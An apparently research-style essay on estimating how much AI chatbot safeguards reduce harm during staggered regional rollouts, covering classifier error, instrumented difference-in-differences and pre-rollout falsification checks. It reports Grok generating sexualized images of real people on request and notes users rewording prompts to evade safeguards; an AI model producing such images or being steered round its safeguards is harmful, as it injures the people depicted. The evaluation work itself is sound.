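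The rates omit some of the traffic where misuse may be most common. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business and developer traffic, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If a safeguard drove misusers into Temporary Chats, the measured rate would fall even though misuse had not. A rollout study should sample every route to the product, or at least check whether the share of excluded traffic changes when the safeguard launches.

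Estimates made before release cannot replace a measured baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected a lower rate in actual use because the forecast left out its other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. Benchmark scores are even less suitable. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's main safety benchmarks use deliberately difficult conversations, and scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because policies and graders change.

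All these figures combine regions, so outside researchers cannot use them to estimate the effect of a regional rollout. Pinterest measures prevalence daily and can break it down by country, but it keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

### A worked measurement: sexualized images from Grok

The Grok study by Fontana and colleagues shows that a harm rate depends on many decisions. Of the 2,039,067 public conversations they collected, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. The media in 1,436 of these had disappeared from X, leaving 50,041. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to have asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok appeared to have made it. One annotator reviewed all of the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as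 the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these lowers the rate to 2.94%.

The range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the uncertainty about consent. Sampling error would widen it by about 0.15 percentage points on either side, and by more once repeat users are taken into account. Human review changed the estimate much more, since the model's flags alone would have given a rate of 5.3%.

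To check the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of them flagged. Their agreement was 0.725 on whether the user had requested such an image and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about whether a picture showed a real person and whether an edit made it more intimate. The model found about 98% of the cases that a majority of the researchers identified, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few.

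That conclusion is too optimistic, because the check gave flagged and unflagged conversations equal weight, while the full dataset contains 18 unflagged conversations for every flagged one. One missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would be enough to produce the 98% figure. If the model missed a case in one of every 100 unflagged conversations throughout the dataset, it missed about 470 cases, and the true rate was 4%. A sample of 100 is too small to tell whether the model missed a handful of cases or more than two thousand.

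The missing media add further uncertainty, because users or X's moderators may have deleted the worst images first. The rate would be 5.8% if all 1,436 lost conversations were cases, and just under 3% if none were. In a rollout study, a developer that removed harmful images faster in the early regions would also lose evidence of that harm. It can avoid this by labelling a sample as soon as the images appear and tracking how many conversations it loses in each region and week.

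There were 3,050 confirmed cases per 100,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, but only about 75 per 100,000 of all the conversations collected. Counting only completed images also leaves out refused requests. If a paywall discouraged harmless image-making more than misuse, the rate would rise even though fewer people were making sexualized images. A study of restrictions on Grok would do better to count all requests for images, including those it refused.

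Harm persisted after X's January restrictions, with cases in more than 4% of image conversations on several days. The data begin five weeks after the restrictions, so they don't show how much the restrictions changed the rate.

### When classifier error changes at the rollout

Most developers will have to rely on a classifier to count rare harms in millions of conversations. The rate it reports depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of harmful conversations it detects, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake:

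observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true rate is 40 per 100,000, sensitivity is 0.9, and false positives add 10 per 100,000. The observed rate is 0.9 × 40 + 10 = 46. After the rollout, users reword their requests to get past the safeguard, and sensitivity falls to 0.7. The true rate is still 40, but the observed rate falls to 0.7 × 40 + 10 = 38. If nothing changes in the late regions, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −8, although the safeguard has prevented no harm. Dividing by a first stage of 0.6 would give an exposure effect of about −13.

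Pre-rollout harm rates cannot reveal this error. Sensitivity was 0.9 in every region before the launch, so early and late regions could have followed identical trends for a year.

Classifier errors that stay constant distort the estimate much less. A constant number of false positives cancels out when researchers subtract one period's rate from another's, and imperfect but constant sensitivity only shrinks the estimate. If the safeguard really lowered the rate from 40 to 28, the measured rate would fall from 46 to 35.2, a drop of 10.8 events instead of 12. The percentage fall would be further off, at 23% instead of 30%, because false positives inflate the baseline. This inflation can be severe when harms are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content is harmful, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.9 make the observed rate 90% too high.

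False positives may also change at the rollout. At Pinterest, they tend to be content that falls just short of breaking the rules, and are rarely innocent. A safeguard that blocks too much would block a lot of this borderline content. If it cut the false positives in the example from 10 to 5, the observed rate would fall by 5 even if harm stayed the same.

### Correcting the measurement

The classifier that measures harm should be separate from the safeguard. Otherwise, any harmful request that the safeguard misses will also be missing from the count. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pinterest experiment in which filters removed items that scored above a threshold. Estimates based on the same scores showed falls of 27.0% and 36.0% in the two content categories, while labels from a separate language model showed falls of 19.4% and 23.5%.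 Judging by the published confidence intervals, neither gap is conclusive by itself, but both are in the direction expected if a filter's own scores exaggerate its success.

The measuring classifier also needs to stay the same throughout the study. A developer that has to replace it should relabel the older conversations with the new version. Switching every region on the same day does not prevent bias. If sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.8 everywhere, the measured rate falls by 4 in a region with a true rate of 40 and by 3 in a region with a true rate of 30, which creates a false effect of −1.

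A separate classifier can still miss reworded requests, so people need to label a random sample of conversations from every region and period, including conversations the classifier did not flag. They should use the same instructions throughout and see old and new conversations from all regions in mixed batches, without dates or locations. This makes their labeling mistakes less likely to change at the rollout. If 40 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain only about four harmful ones. Developers can therefore sample suspicious conversations more heavily, as long as they know each conversation's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

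With estimates of both error rates, researchers can recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, and that Dobi and colleagues apply to content labels:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the false-positive rate is small enough to leave out of the divisor. The formula gives (46 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 40 before the rollout and (38 − 10) ÷ 0.7 = 40 after it, so the false effect disappears, but only if the researchers estimate sensitivity again after the rollout. Using the old value of 0.9 gives a rate of 31 and a false effect of −9, which is slightly worse than no correction.

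Sensitivity may also differ between regions, for example because of language. Xu and colleagues use a single calibration for all countries, and their estimates for six countries agree with separate labels. They warn that the same approach could bias comparisons between content areas such as art and home decor, where the same score can mean different things. A rollout could create a similar difference in what a score means between early and late regions.

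Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning are newer ways to combine model and human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes both as methods for correcting the bias that arises when researchers treat a model's labels as true. In the simplest version, researchers take the classifier's rate for all conversations and add the human rate minus the classifier's rate in the random sample. In the example, this correction is −6 before the rollout and +2 after it, so the corrected rate is 40 both times. Researchers can apply the correction separately to each region and period before computing difference-in-differences. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including the R package dsl.

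The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the correction. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) shows that one natural way of computing this margin by resampling the classifier's labels is generally invalid unless the true labels are independent of the other variables in the regression. In a rollout study, the labels record harm and one of the other variables is the rollout, so meeting this condition would mean assuming the safeguard has no effect.

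Some developers may want to avoid human labelling because the material is disturbing. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect AI labels instead, which requires stronger assumptions about their errors. Those assumptions would be hard to defend here, because a rewording that causes one model to mislabel the material may well have the same effect on the others.

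Researchers can also calculate how much measurement error it would take to overturn their result. *RAW* (2026), a causal study of refusals by deployed chatbots, does this for labels made by a language model. It also repeats the analysis with an independent model and finds the same main pattern. Suppose that in a rollout study the observed rate falls from 46 to 34 in the early regions and stays at 46 in the late ones. Sensitivity would have to drop from 0.9 to 0.6 to produce this fall without a real change in harm, assuming false positives stay the same. If the human-labelled sample shows that sensitivity after the rollout was at least 0.75, the true rate fell by at least 8.

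## Computing the effect from staggered waves

A developer with harm rates and coverage for every region can compute the exposure effect by dividing the difference-in-differences in harm rates by the difference-in-differences in coverage. This is simple arithmetic when there is a single launch date. With several waves, each a set of regions that get the safeguard on the same date, the usual regression can give a misleading estimate even when every assumption behind the division holds. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Miyaji, 2026) sets out those assumptions for a staggered rollout and gives an estimator that avoids the problem. The paper's examples are policies such as school reforms, but the method does not depend on the subject.

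### The ratio for one wave

The method divides time into periods, such as months, and labels each wave by the period in which the rollout reaches it. For wave w and any period t from its launch onwards:

exposure effect(w, t) = [ΔY(wave w) − ΔY(comparison)] ÷ [ΔD(wave w) − ΔD(comparison)]

To estimate the safeguard's effect, take the change in the harm rate (ΔY) and the change in the share of conversations covered (ΔD) in each group of regions. Both changes run from the last period before the launch to period t. The comparison regions are those the rollout has not reached by period t, whether they get the safeguard later or never. The estimate is the difference in ΔY between the launch regions and the comparison regions, divided by the difference in ΔD. Economists call this ratio the Wald-DID.

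In the running example, suppose a small pilot had already covered 5% of conversations everywhere before the launch.

| Regions | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change in coverage | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 65% | +60 points | −9 |
| Late | 5% | 5% | 0 | +3 |
| Early minus late | 0 | +60 points | +60 points | −12 |

The exposure effect is −12 ÷ 0.60 = −20 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, the same as without a pilot, because the 5% cancels out.

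The division works because the rollout changes coverage for only some conversations. In the early regions after the launch, 5% of conversations would have been covered without the rollout, and 35% are still uncovered. The other 60%, called the compliers, are covered because of the rollout. If the rollout affects harm only through coverage, the whole reduction of 12 must have happened among the compliers.

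Miyaji first derives this result for data that follow the same units over time, then extends it to data in which each unit appears only once, such as conversation logs. The extension holds only if the mix of conversations stays comparable. Raaschou-Pedersen (2026), in *Doubly Robust Instrumented Difference-in-Differences*, assumes that each wave's share of observations and the characteristics of the people in each wave do not change between periods. A safeguard that drives away harmless users in the early regions would violate this assumption. Following a fixed set of accounts avoids the problem.

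If users in early and late regions differ in age or language, and harm is changing differently across age or language groups, researchers can adjust for those differences. Raaschou-Pedersen's estimator, available in the Python package idid, adjusts the numerator and denominator of the ratio separately. It combines a model of which users are in early regions with a model of how outcomes change, and gives a consistent estimate if either model is correct.

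### What the assumptions mean for a safeguard

| Assumption | Meaning for a safeguard | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Once the rollout reaches a region, it stays there | The developer withdraws the safeguard after complaints |
| No carryover | Harm this month depends on coverage this month, not on earlier coverage | A ban outlasts the coverage that led to it |
| Exclusion restriction | The rollout affects harm only through coverage | The developer sends all users a warning on launch day |
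| Monotonicity | The rollout never removes anyone from coverage | Users switch to an uncovered version to escape |
| No anticipation | The coming launch does not change coverage beforehand | Users join the pilot because they have heard about the launch |
| Parallel trends in coverage | Without the rollout, coverage would have changed equally in both groups | The pilot expands only in late regions |
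| Parallel trends in harm | Without the rollout, harm rates would have changed equally in both groups | A new method of misuse spreads faster in early regions |
| Relevance | The rollout raises coverage | Almost nobody installs the update |

Only the rollout has to be permanent. An individual user can gain and lose coverage from month to month.

Account bans are the most likely source of carryover. Suppose the safeguard leads to a ban in March, and the banned person would otherwise have used an old, uncovered version of the app in April. The ban prevents harm in April, but the ratio wrongly counts this as an effect of April's coverage. If such bans account for 2 of the 12 events prevented, the effect of current coverage is −10 ÷ 0.60, or about −17, rather than −20.

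One remedy is to count users as exposed from the first time the safeguard covers them, even if they later lose coverage. The lasting effect of a ban is then counted in the exposed group. But the estimate becomes an average over people covered for a week and people covered for months. It also has to use a fixed list of users, because banned accounts no longer produce conversations.

Imbens's reassurance that a few violations of monotonicity do little damage does not apply if the safeguard has an unusually large effect on the people who leave coverage, as it may well have here. Suppose the rollout brings 62% of conversations under coverage (the compliers) and pushes 2% out. Coverage prevents 20 events per 100,000 conversations in the first group but would prevent 200 in the second, which consists of determined misusers. The rollout effect is then −0.62 × 20 + 0.02 × 200 = −8.4 events per 100,000,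 and dividing by the net change in coverage of 0.60 gives −14. This understates the effect on the compliers, which is −20, by 30%.

Miyaji points out one testable implication of monotonicity, that the rollout must not lower average coverage in any period after the launch. This example would pass, since coverage rises by 60 points. Account histories are a better check because they show who was covered before the launch but not after it.

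If the developer announces the safeguard in advance, Miyaji proposes moving the baseline back. For an announcement one month before launch, researchers would measure changes from the last month before the announcement. They would also drop comparison regions whose own launch is less than a month away, because people there may already be reacting. This works only if researchers know how early the reaction began.

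### Why −20 is not a 50% reduction

The estimate of −20 is for compliers in the early regions in one period. It may differ in another wave, or in the same wave three months later, when more people have updated the app and the group of compliers has changed.

The early regions' starting rate of 40 is for all conversations, including those the rollout never covered, so dividing −20 by it does not show that the safeguard halves harm. If determined misusers stay uncovered, the compliers' rate would have been lower than the region's even without the safeguard.

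A developer can estimate the compliers' own rate if its logs record whether each harmful event occurred in a covered conversation. The table splits the running example's harm rates this way. Its figures are invented and give events per 100,000 conversations, whether covered or not.

| Harmful events | Early, before | Early, after | Late, before | Late, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In uncovered conversations | 39 | 24 | 29 | 32 |
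| In covered conversations | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 31 | 30 | 33 |

Events in uncovered conversations fell by 15 in the early regions and rose by 3 in the late ones, a relative fall of 18. These 18 events are the harm that would have occurred in the compliers' conversations without the safeguard, so their rate would have been 18 ÷ 0.60 = 30 per 100,000. Events in covered conversations rose by 6 relative to the late regions, so the compliers' rate with the safeguard was 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 per 100,000. The safeguard therefore cut their rate by two-thirds.

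This calculation is valid only if parallel trends hold separately for the two kinds of events, a stronger condition than the −20 requires. A developer that cannot defend that condition can still report a percentage for the region as a whole. The rollout lowered the early regions' rate by 28%, from a predicted 43 to 31.

### Additive or proportional change

The predicted rate of 43 comes from adding the late regions' rise as 3 events. Applying the rise as a 10% increase instead gives a predicted rate of 44 and a rollout effect of −13, so the exposure effect is −13 ÷ 0.60 = −21.7.

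The difference between the two predictions is small here because the late regions' rate changed by only 10%. The difference equals the starting gap between the groups times that proportional change, or 10 × 0.10 = 1 event. If the late regions' rate had risen by half, from 30 to 45, the predictions would have been 55 and 60. The two methods agree only if both groups start at the same rate or the late regions' rate does not change.

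According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the recent literature, it is often unclear which form of parallel trends should hold. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the assumption survives every increasing transformation of the outcome essentially only if the treatment is as good as random, untreated outcomes are stable over time, or the population is a mixture of a group of each kind. This result applies directly to outcomes such as the number of harmful events per user. When the outcome is only whether a conversation is harmful, parallel trends survives any relabelling of "yes" and "no", but it can still hold for additive changes in the regional rate and fail for proportional ones, or the reverse.

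Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether the scale matters and apply it to data on American minimum wages. For 2007 to 2015, they reject the hypothesis that the scale does not matter (p < 0.001), but for 2010 to 2015 they do not (p = 0.29). Passing the test does not prove that the scale is irrelevant, but the result is one more reason to prefer a short study.

Some developers may have reason to prefer one scale. If a model update makes each attempt at misuse 10% more likely to succeed, harm should rise by the same proportion in every region. If a single group opens the same number of accounts per 100,000 users in every region, an additive change is more plausible. Without such a reason, researchers should report both estimates and treat a conclusion that holds on only one scale as unproven.

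Poisson regression is a convenient way to estimate the proportional version because it can include weeks in which a region has no harmful events, when the logarithm of the harm rate is undefined. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) illustrates this approach with data on bribes. The average payment in one group fell by 75%, from 4,742 to 1,172 Mozambican meticais. If the other group's average had fallen by the same proportion, it would have ended at 2,602, which implies that it started at about 10,500. A fall of the same amount would have left it near 7,000. When the shared change is this large, the choice between proportions and amounts can easily matter more than sampling error.

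In the running example, the Poisson estimate of the rollout effect would be 31 ÷ 44 = 0.70, a 30% fall in the early regions' harm rate. Dividing 30% by the first stage of 0.60 would not give the percentage effect on compliers, because compliers' starting rate differs from the region's.

### Combining several waves

Suppose a second wave has as many conversations as the first. When the rollout reaches it, harm falls by 6 events relative to the regions still waiting, and coverage rises by 20 percentage points. The exposure effect in this wave is −6 ÷ 0.20 = −30 events.

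The simple average of −20 and −30 is −25, but the first wave contains three times as many newly covered conversations. Weighting each estimate by its first stage gives:

(0.60 × −20 + 0.20 × −30) ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = −22.5

This is the average effect across all conversations newly covered in either wave. If the waves differ in size, the weights should also reflect their sizes. If the second wave had three times as many conversations as the first, both would contain the same number of newly covered conversations, and the average would be −25.

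Miyaji recommends choosing weights to suit the question rather than using the first-stage weights by default. A developer deciding about a region that closely resembles the second wave should give more weight to −30. The developer should also report each wave separately, since an average can hide that a safeguard works in one language and fails in another.

Differences between waves are harder to explain. The second wave's larger effect could come from its users, from changes in misuse by the time it launched, or from how long the safeguard had been running. Arkhangelsky and Imbens note that data from a staggered rollout cannot separate effects that develop after adoption from differences between adoption dates and between calendar periods. A developer can compare the waves at the same number of months after launch, but the comparison will then cover different calendar months for each wave.

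### How the usual regression goes wrong

Researchers often estimate everything at once with a two-way fixed-effects instrumental-variable regression. For region r in period t:

Y(r,t) = α(r) + λ(t) + β · D(r,t) + ε(r,t)

This is the model from the Change.org study, except that coverage, D, replaces access, and the rollout, Z(r,t), is the instrument for coverage. With two groups and two periods, β equals the Wald-DID. Miyaji (2024) shows in *Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs* that with more waves, β is a weighted average of many such ratios.

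Some of these ratios compare a wave with regions the rollout has not reached, which is reasonable. Others compare a newly reached wave with regions that already have the safeguard. If the safeguard's effect in those regions is still growing, the regression wrongly counts that growth as part of the trend that would have occurred anyway.

Suppose that when the second wave launches, more people in the first wave update their apps, which raises coverage there by another 10 percentage points and moves the rollout effect from −12 to −20. Nothing else changes. If the first wave is the comparison for the second, the estimated change in harm is −6 − (−8) = +2 and the change in coverage is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The ratio is +20, so the safeguard appears to cause harm even though it prevents harm in both waves.

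The full regression averages this figure with the better comparisons, so its overall result may still have the right sign. But the first wave's later effects enter the bad comparison with a negative weight, so the more harm the safeguard prevents in those regions later on, the worse it looks. Miyaji finds that, despite receiving little weight, bad comparisons caused a substantial downward bias in a study of how the share of female police officers affects killings by intimate partners.

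The problem disappears if the rollout's effects on both coverage and harm stay constant within each wave after its launch. This is unlikely for a safeguard that arrives through app updates or that people learn to evade. Even then, the regression's weights depend partly on launch dates, and a wave that launches near the middle of the study counts for more. In Miyaji's numerical example, two waves have constant effects of 60 and 100 and first stages of 0.15 and 0.10. The regression gives 72.8, while weighting by first stage gives 76. (The paper prints 84 for this average, apparently because it swaps the two weights.)

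Randomizing the rollout order does not fully solve the problem. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that, for a treatment with complete coverage, random adoption dates make the standard estimator unbiased for a particular weighted average of effects. Miyaji finds that with partial coverage, the instrumental-variable regression can give some effects negative weight even when the dates are random.

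### Stacked two-stage least squares

The solution is to make only the good comparisons. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes earlier studies that did this for ordinary difference-in-differences by building a separate dataset for each treated group and its controls. Miyaji's stacked two-stage least squares applies the same idea to the ratio:

1. Choose one wave and one period after its launch.
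2. Keep only that wave and the regions the rollout has not reached by then. Keep only the chosen period and the last period before the launch.
3. In this small dataset, regress harm on coverage, with one indicator for the wave and another for the later period. Use the product of the two indicators as the instrument. The coefficient on coverage is the Wald-DID.
4. Repeat for every wave and period, then average the results with weights chosen for the question.

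Regions that already have the safeguard never serve as controls, so growth in its effect cannot bias the estimate for another wave. This leaves a lot of data unused. Unless some regions stay without the safeguard, no controls remain once the last wave launches, so later periods cannot contribute and the effect in the last wave cannot be estimated. A developer should therefore decide before the rollout how long the last regions will wait.

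Each estimate also depends heavily on the single period before the launch, so each period should be long enough to average out unusual weeks. Miyaji provides confidence bands that cover all waves and periods together, but the version for grouped data needs many groups, which a regional rollout may not have.

### A test case: schooling in the United Kingdom

Miyaji applies the method to Philip Oreopoulos's well-known study of education and earnings. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and Northern Ireland did the same in 1957. Oreopoulos used this difference in timing as an instrument for years of schooling. The reform corresponds to the safeguard's rollout, and birth cohorts correspond to months.

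| Method | Effect of a year of schooling on log earnings | 95% confidence interval | People in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regression | −0.009 | −0.090 to 0.072 | 82,790 |
| Stacked method | 0.240 | 0.047 to 0.434 | 29,077 |
| Stacked method, adjusted for age | 0.164 | −0.012 to 0.340 | 18,711 |

The usual regression suggests that an extra year of school has no effect on earnings, while the stacked estimate is 0.240, an increase of about 27%. For cohorts that turned 14 from 1957 onwards, the regression uses Northern Ireland as a control for Britain, although both already had the reform. Miyaji's decomposition shows that all of these comparisons have negative weight. The stacked method drops those cohorts, which more than doubles the standard error.

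Age explains part of the remaining difference. In the surveys, people from later cohorts were older in Britain than in Northern Ireland, and earnings usually rise with age. Comparing people in the same five-year age group lowers the estimate to 0.164, close to the 0.06 to 0.15 typical of developed countries. Oreopoulos's corrected version of the usual regression, which controlled for age, gave 0.108, so the contrast between −0.009 and 0.240 overstates how much the choice between the two methods matters.

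The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Parliament passed the reform in 1944, and some families may have responded before 1947. Moving the baseline back by one, two or three years changes the estimate from 0.240 to −0.008, 0.105 and −0.004, respectively. With the age adjustment, all three estimates are negative, and all six confidence intervals include zero. The application is good evidence that the usual regression can make bad comparisons in real data, but weak evidence that the true return to schooling is 0.240 or 0.164. A developer should repeat its own analysis with several baselines to check whether its estimate also depends on that choice.

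### When coverage changes without the rollout

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, study the same ratio under different assumptions. They ask about switchers, the people in the early regions who became covered between the two dates for whatever reason. Miyaji asks about compliers, who became covered because of the rollout. In the running example, the two groups are the same size, because coverage in the late regions stayed at 5%.

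They can differ greatly if the pilot is growing. Suppose the developer adds high-risk accounts to the pilot, which raises coverage in the late regions from 5% to 15% and prevents 80 harmful events per 100,000 newly covered conversations. Harm there is then 8 events per 100,000 conversations lower than it would have been without the added coverage. In the early regions, coverage still rises by 60 percentage points, and harm is 12 events per 100,000 conversations lower than it would have been without that rise. The ratio is (−12 + 8) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = −8.

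If the pilot would have grown equally in the early regions without the rollout, −8 is the correct effect for compliers. Of the 60 points of new coverage there, 10 would have come from the pilot and accounted for 8 of the 12 events prevented. The rollout added the other 50 points and prevented the other 4 events. For switchers, the correct effect is −20, which is all 12 events divided by 60 points. Someone judging the rollout needs −8, while someone judging the safeguard may prefer −20. But if the pilot grew only in the late regions, coverage trends were not parallel and −8 is not the correct effect for either group.

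For the ratio to measure the effect on switchers, Fuzzy DID requires three things:

- Harm without any coverage would have followed parallel trends in the two groups.
- The safeguard's average effect on people already covered at the start does not change over time.
- Either coverage in the comparison regions stays constant, or the safeguard has the same average effect on switchers in both groups.

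The example violates the third condition. If the effect were larger in the late regions, the ratio could even become positive although the safeguard prevented harm for everyone it covered. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that this problem arises in practice. They revisited economist Esther Duflo's study of schooling and wages, in which schooling had also risen in the control group. When they built a new control group with stable schooling, the ratio doubled.

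Miyaji does not need the second condition, because the parallel trends assumption is about what harm would have been if the pilot had kept running. If an update makes the safeguard more effective for pilot users everywhere, the change cancels out as long as it lowers the overall harm rate equally in both groups. Researchers can also compare this harm rate across regions before the launch, because the logs record it. They cannot observe what the harm rate among pilot users would have been without any coverage. Miyaji's assumptions are therefore usually the better choice for judging a rollout.

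De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille offer a time-corrected ratio that avoids the second condition too, though it still requires constant coverage in the late regions. It uses the late regions to estimate separate trends for covered and uncovered people, then applies those trends to the corresponding groups in the early regions. In the running example it also gives −20, because the early and late regions both began with 5% coverage and the separate trends add up to the overall one. The correction matters when the pilot was larger in some regions than in others.

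A simpler precaution is to leave out everyone the pilot covered before the launch. Picchetti (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, shows that this removes the error caused by changing effects on people already covered. Error can still come from people who would have gained coverage without the rollout and from differences in underlying trends. Both errors are zero on average if every unit has the same chance of being in the early group. A developer that can randomize its rollout order therefore needs far fewer assumptions about pilots and trends, though it still needs the exclusion restriction. With a dozen regions, an unlucky draw can also leave the groups badly matched.

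## Using pre-rollout harm rates as a falsification check

A safeguard cannot affect harm before it launches, unless people react to news of it. If harm rates in early and late regions were already diverging before the launch, something other than the safeguard was responsible, and it may have kept affecting harm rates afterwards. Comparing pre-rollout harm rates is therefore a falsification test, which can show that a design is invalid but not that it is valid.

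Such tests are common in economics. Danieli and colleagues surveyed the most-cited instrumental-variable papers that five leading economics journals published between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 51% ran some falsification test, and 75% of those used negative control outcomes. Most papers tested only a few variables, with a median of 3.5, and 35% relied on just one.

### The theory of negative control outcomes

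The theory starts from a particular worry about the instrument, which is that an unobserved variable, U, connects it to the outcome by some route other than exposure. In a rollout, U might be the local demand for misuse. It certainly affects harm, and the worry is that the developer also took it into account when choosing which regions went first. Nobody can observe U, but pre-rollout harm can stand in for it as a negative control outcome, NC, if it meets two conditions:

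- NC has no link to the instrument except through U. Among regions with the same demand for misuse, those with more past harm were no more likely to go first.
- NC is related to U. Regions with more demand for misuse did have more harm before the rollout.

Danieli and colleagues prove that if such a variable, NC, is associated with the instrument, the design violates either outcome independence or the exclusion restriction. NC can be linked to the instrument only through U, so an association between NC and the instrument means that U is associated with the instrument too. By their definition of U, a valid instrument would be unrelated to it, so this instrument is invalid.

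One of their examples is Martin and Yurukoglu's study of how watching Fox News affects voting. Its instrument is the channel's position in the local cable line-up, because channels with low numbers attract more viewers. Cable companies might have given Fox News a low number in conservative areas, which would have voted Republican anyway. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign that channel position was related to the Republican vote share in 1996, which is a good proxy for how conservative an area was.

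Other variables look suitable but fail one of the conditions. Several studies of air pollution used hospital admissions for non-respiratory illness as a negative control. But pollution fills hospitals with respiratory patients, and the crowding affects admissions for other illnesses, so even a valid instrument for pollution would be associated with those admissions. In a rollout, the share of users with the newest app might differ between waves because the developer started where updates were quickest. That difference would not bias the estimate if app version is unrelated to misuse. The share of conversations about cooking is probably unrelated to demand for misuse, so finding no difference in it would not be reassuring.

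Testing several good negative controls together makes the check more sensitive. Danieli and colleagues reanalysed two well-known studies, one on Chinese imports and American jobs, the other on school lotteries. In both, a larger set of negative controls revealed a problem that a single control had missed. A developer could test several categories of harm, account age and the mix of languages, all measured before the launch.

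### When a valid design fails

A failed check may also mean that the regression has the wrong form. Suppose a developer divides its regions into equal numbers of small, medium and large ones, and draws lots within each class to decide which get the safeguard first. Medium regions have an 80% chance of going first, and the others have a 20% chance. Medium regions also have more misuse, with 40 events per 100,000 conversations compared with 30 elsewhere.

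The draw is fair within each size class, so the instrument is valid once the analysis accounts for size. Most early regions are medium, and the average harm rate before the rollout is 36.7 in the early regions and 31.1 in the late ones. Controlling for size as a single number (1, 2 or 3) does not reduce this gap of 5.6, because neither harm nor the chance of going first rises steadily with size. Giving each class its own indicator removes the gap. Two-stage least squares, the usual regression method for instruments, also needs the controls to have the right form, so failing the check with the single-number control is still useful as a reason to change the regression rather than abandon the rollout.

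The lottery study also failed for a fixable reason. Its instrument depended partly on the quality of each student's neighbourhood school, which the analysis had not controlled for.

In difference-in-differences, whether the pre-rollout check passes can depend on the scale used to measure harm. If harm grows by 10% each month everywhere but starts higher in the regions that get the safeguard first, the check fails when it compares absolute changes and passes when it compares percentage changes. Picking whichever scale passes makes the test much weaker, so a developer should choose the scale in advance or report results on both.

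### Independence, parallel trends and exclusion

The check tests different assumptions depending on how the study estimates the safeguard's effect. If the study compares early with late regions after the rollout, a difference in their past harm rates is evidence against outcome independence. Difference-in-differences allows a fixed gap between the regions' harm rates, so the relevant negative control is the change in harm rates between two pre-rollout months. Similar changes in early and late regions support the parallel trends assumption but do not test it directly, because it concerns the months after the launch.

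This check cannot detect the most worrying violation of the exclusion restriction, although people sometimes describe it as a test of that restriction. Suppose the developer doubles its moderation team in the early regions on launch day, and the extra moderators prevent 4 of the 12 events, whether or not the safeguard covers the conversation. The exposure effect is then −8 ÷ 0.60, or about −13, rather than −20. Early and late regions could have had identical histories for the two years before launch, so even perfect data from those years would not reveal the error, and detecting it requires outcomes from after the launch.

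Pre-rollout harm rates can reveal some problems with the estimate. If extra moderators started work six weeks before the launch, harm would begin falling in the early regions then, and the check could detect it. The check would also detect a fall in harm if an announcement frightened people away before the safeguard covered anyone. Miyaji notes that equal changes in harm before the rollout follow from several assumptions together, including parallel trends, no anticipation and the exclusion restriction. A failed check could come from a violation of any of these assumptions.

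Papers also differ in what they call a violation of the exclusion restriction. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the term for any bias in an instrumental-variable study of this kind, in any period before or after the change. Pre-rollout data do test exclusion in that broad sense, but only for the pre-rollout period.

### Running the check

For each wave w and each month t before its launch, the developer calculates:

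harm check(w, t) = change in harm in wave w − change in harm in the comparison regions

Both changes run from month t − 1 to month t, and the result should be close to zero. The developer then repeats the calculation with coverage in place of harm. If a pilot had been growing by 5 percentage points a month in the early regions only, the rollout probably did not cause all of the 60-point rise in coverage there. Miyaji recommends both checks because estimating the exposure effect requires parallel trends in both coverage and harm. Standard software for staggered difference-in-differences can run both checks, with the rollout as the treatment and harm or coverage as the outcome.

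The developer should look at each wave separately. If harm was rising by 3 events a month in one wave and falling by 3 in another, relative to the comparison regions, the average would be zero and would hide both problems.

However, testing each month separately produces false alarms. With three waves, six monthly changes and two measures, there are 36 tests. If they were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. Joint confidence bands solve this because they are wide enough to cover all the true values at once 95% of the time. Miyaji computes them by reweighting the data at random many times, recording the largest standardized deviation each time, and using the 95th percentile of those deviations to set the width.

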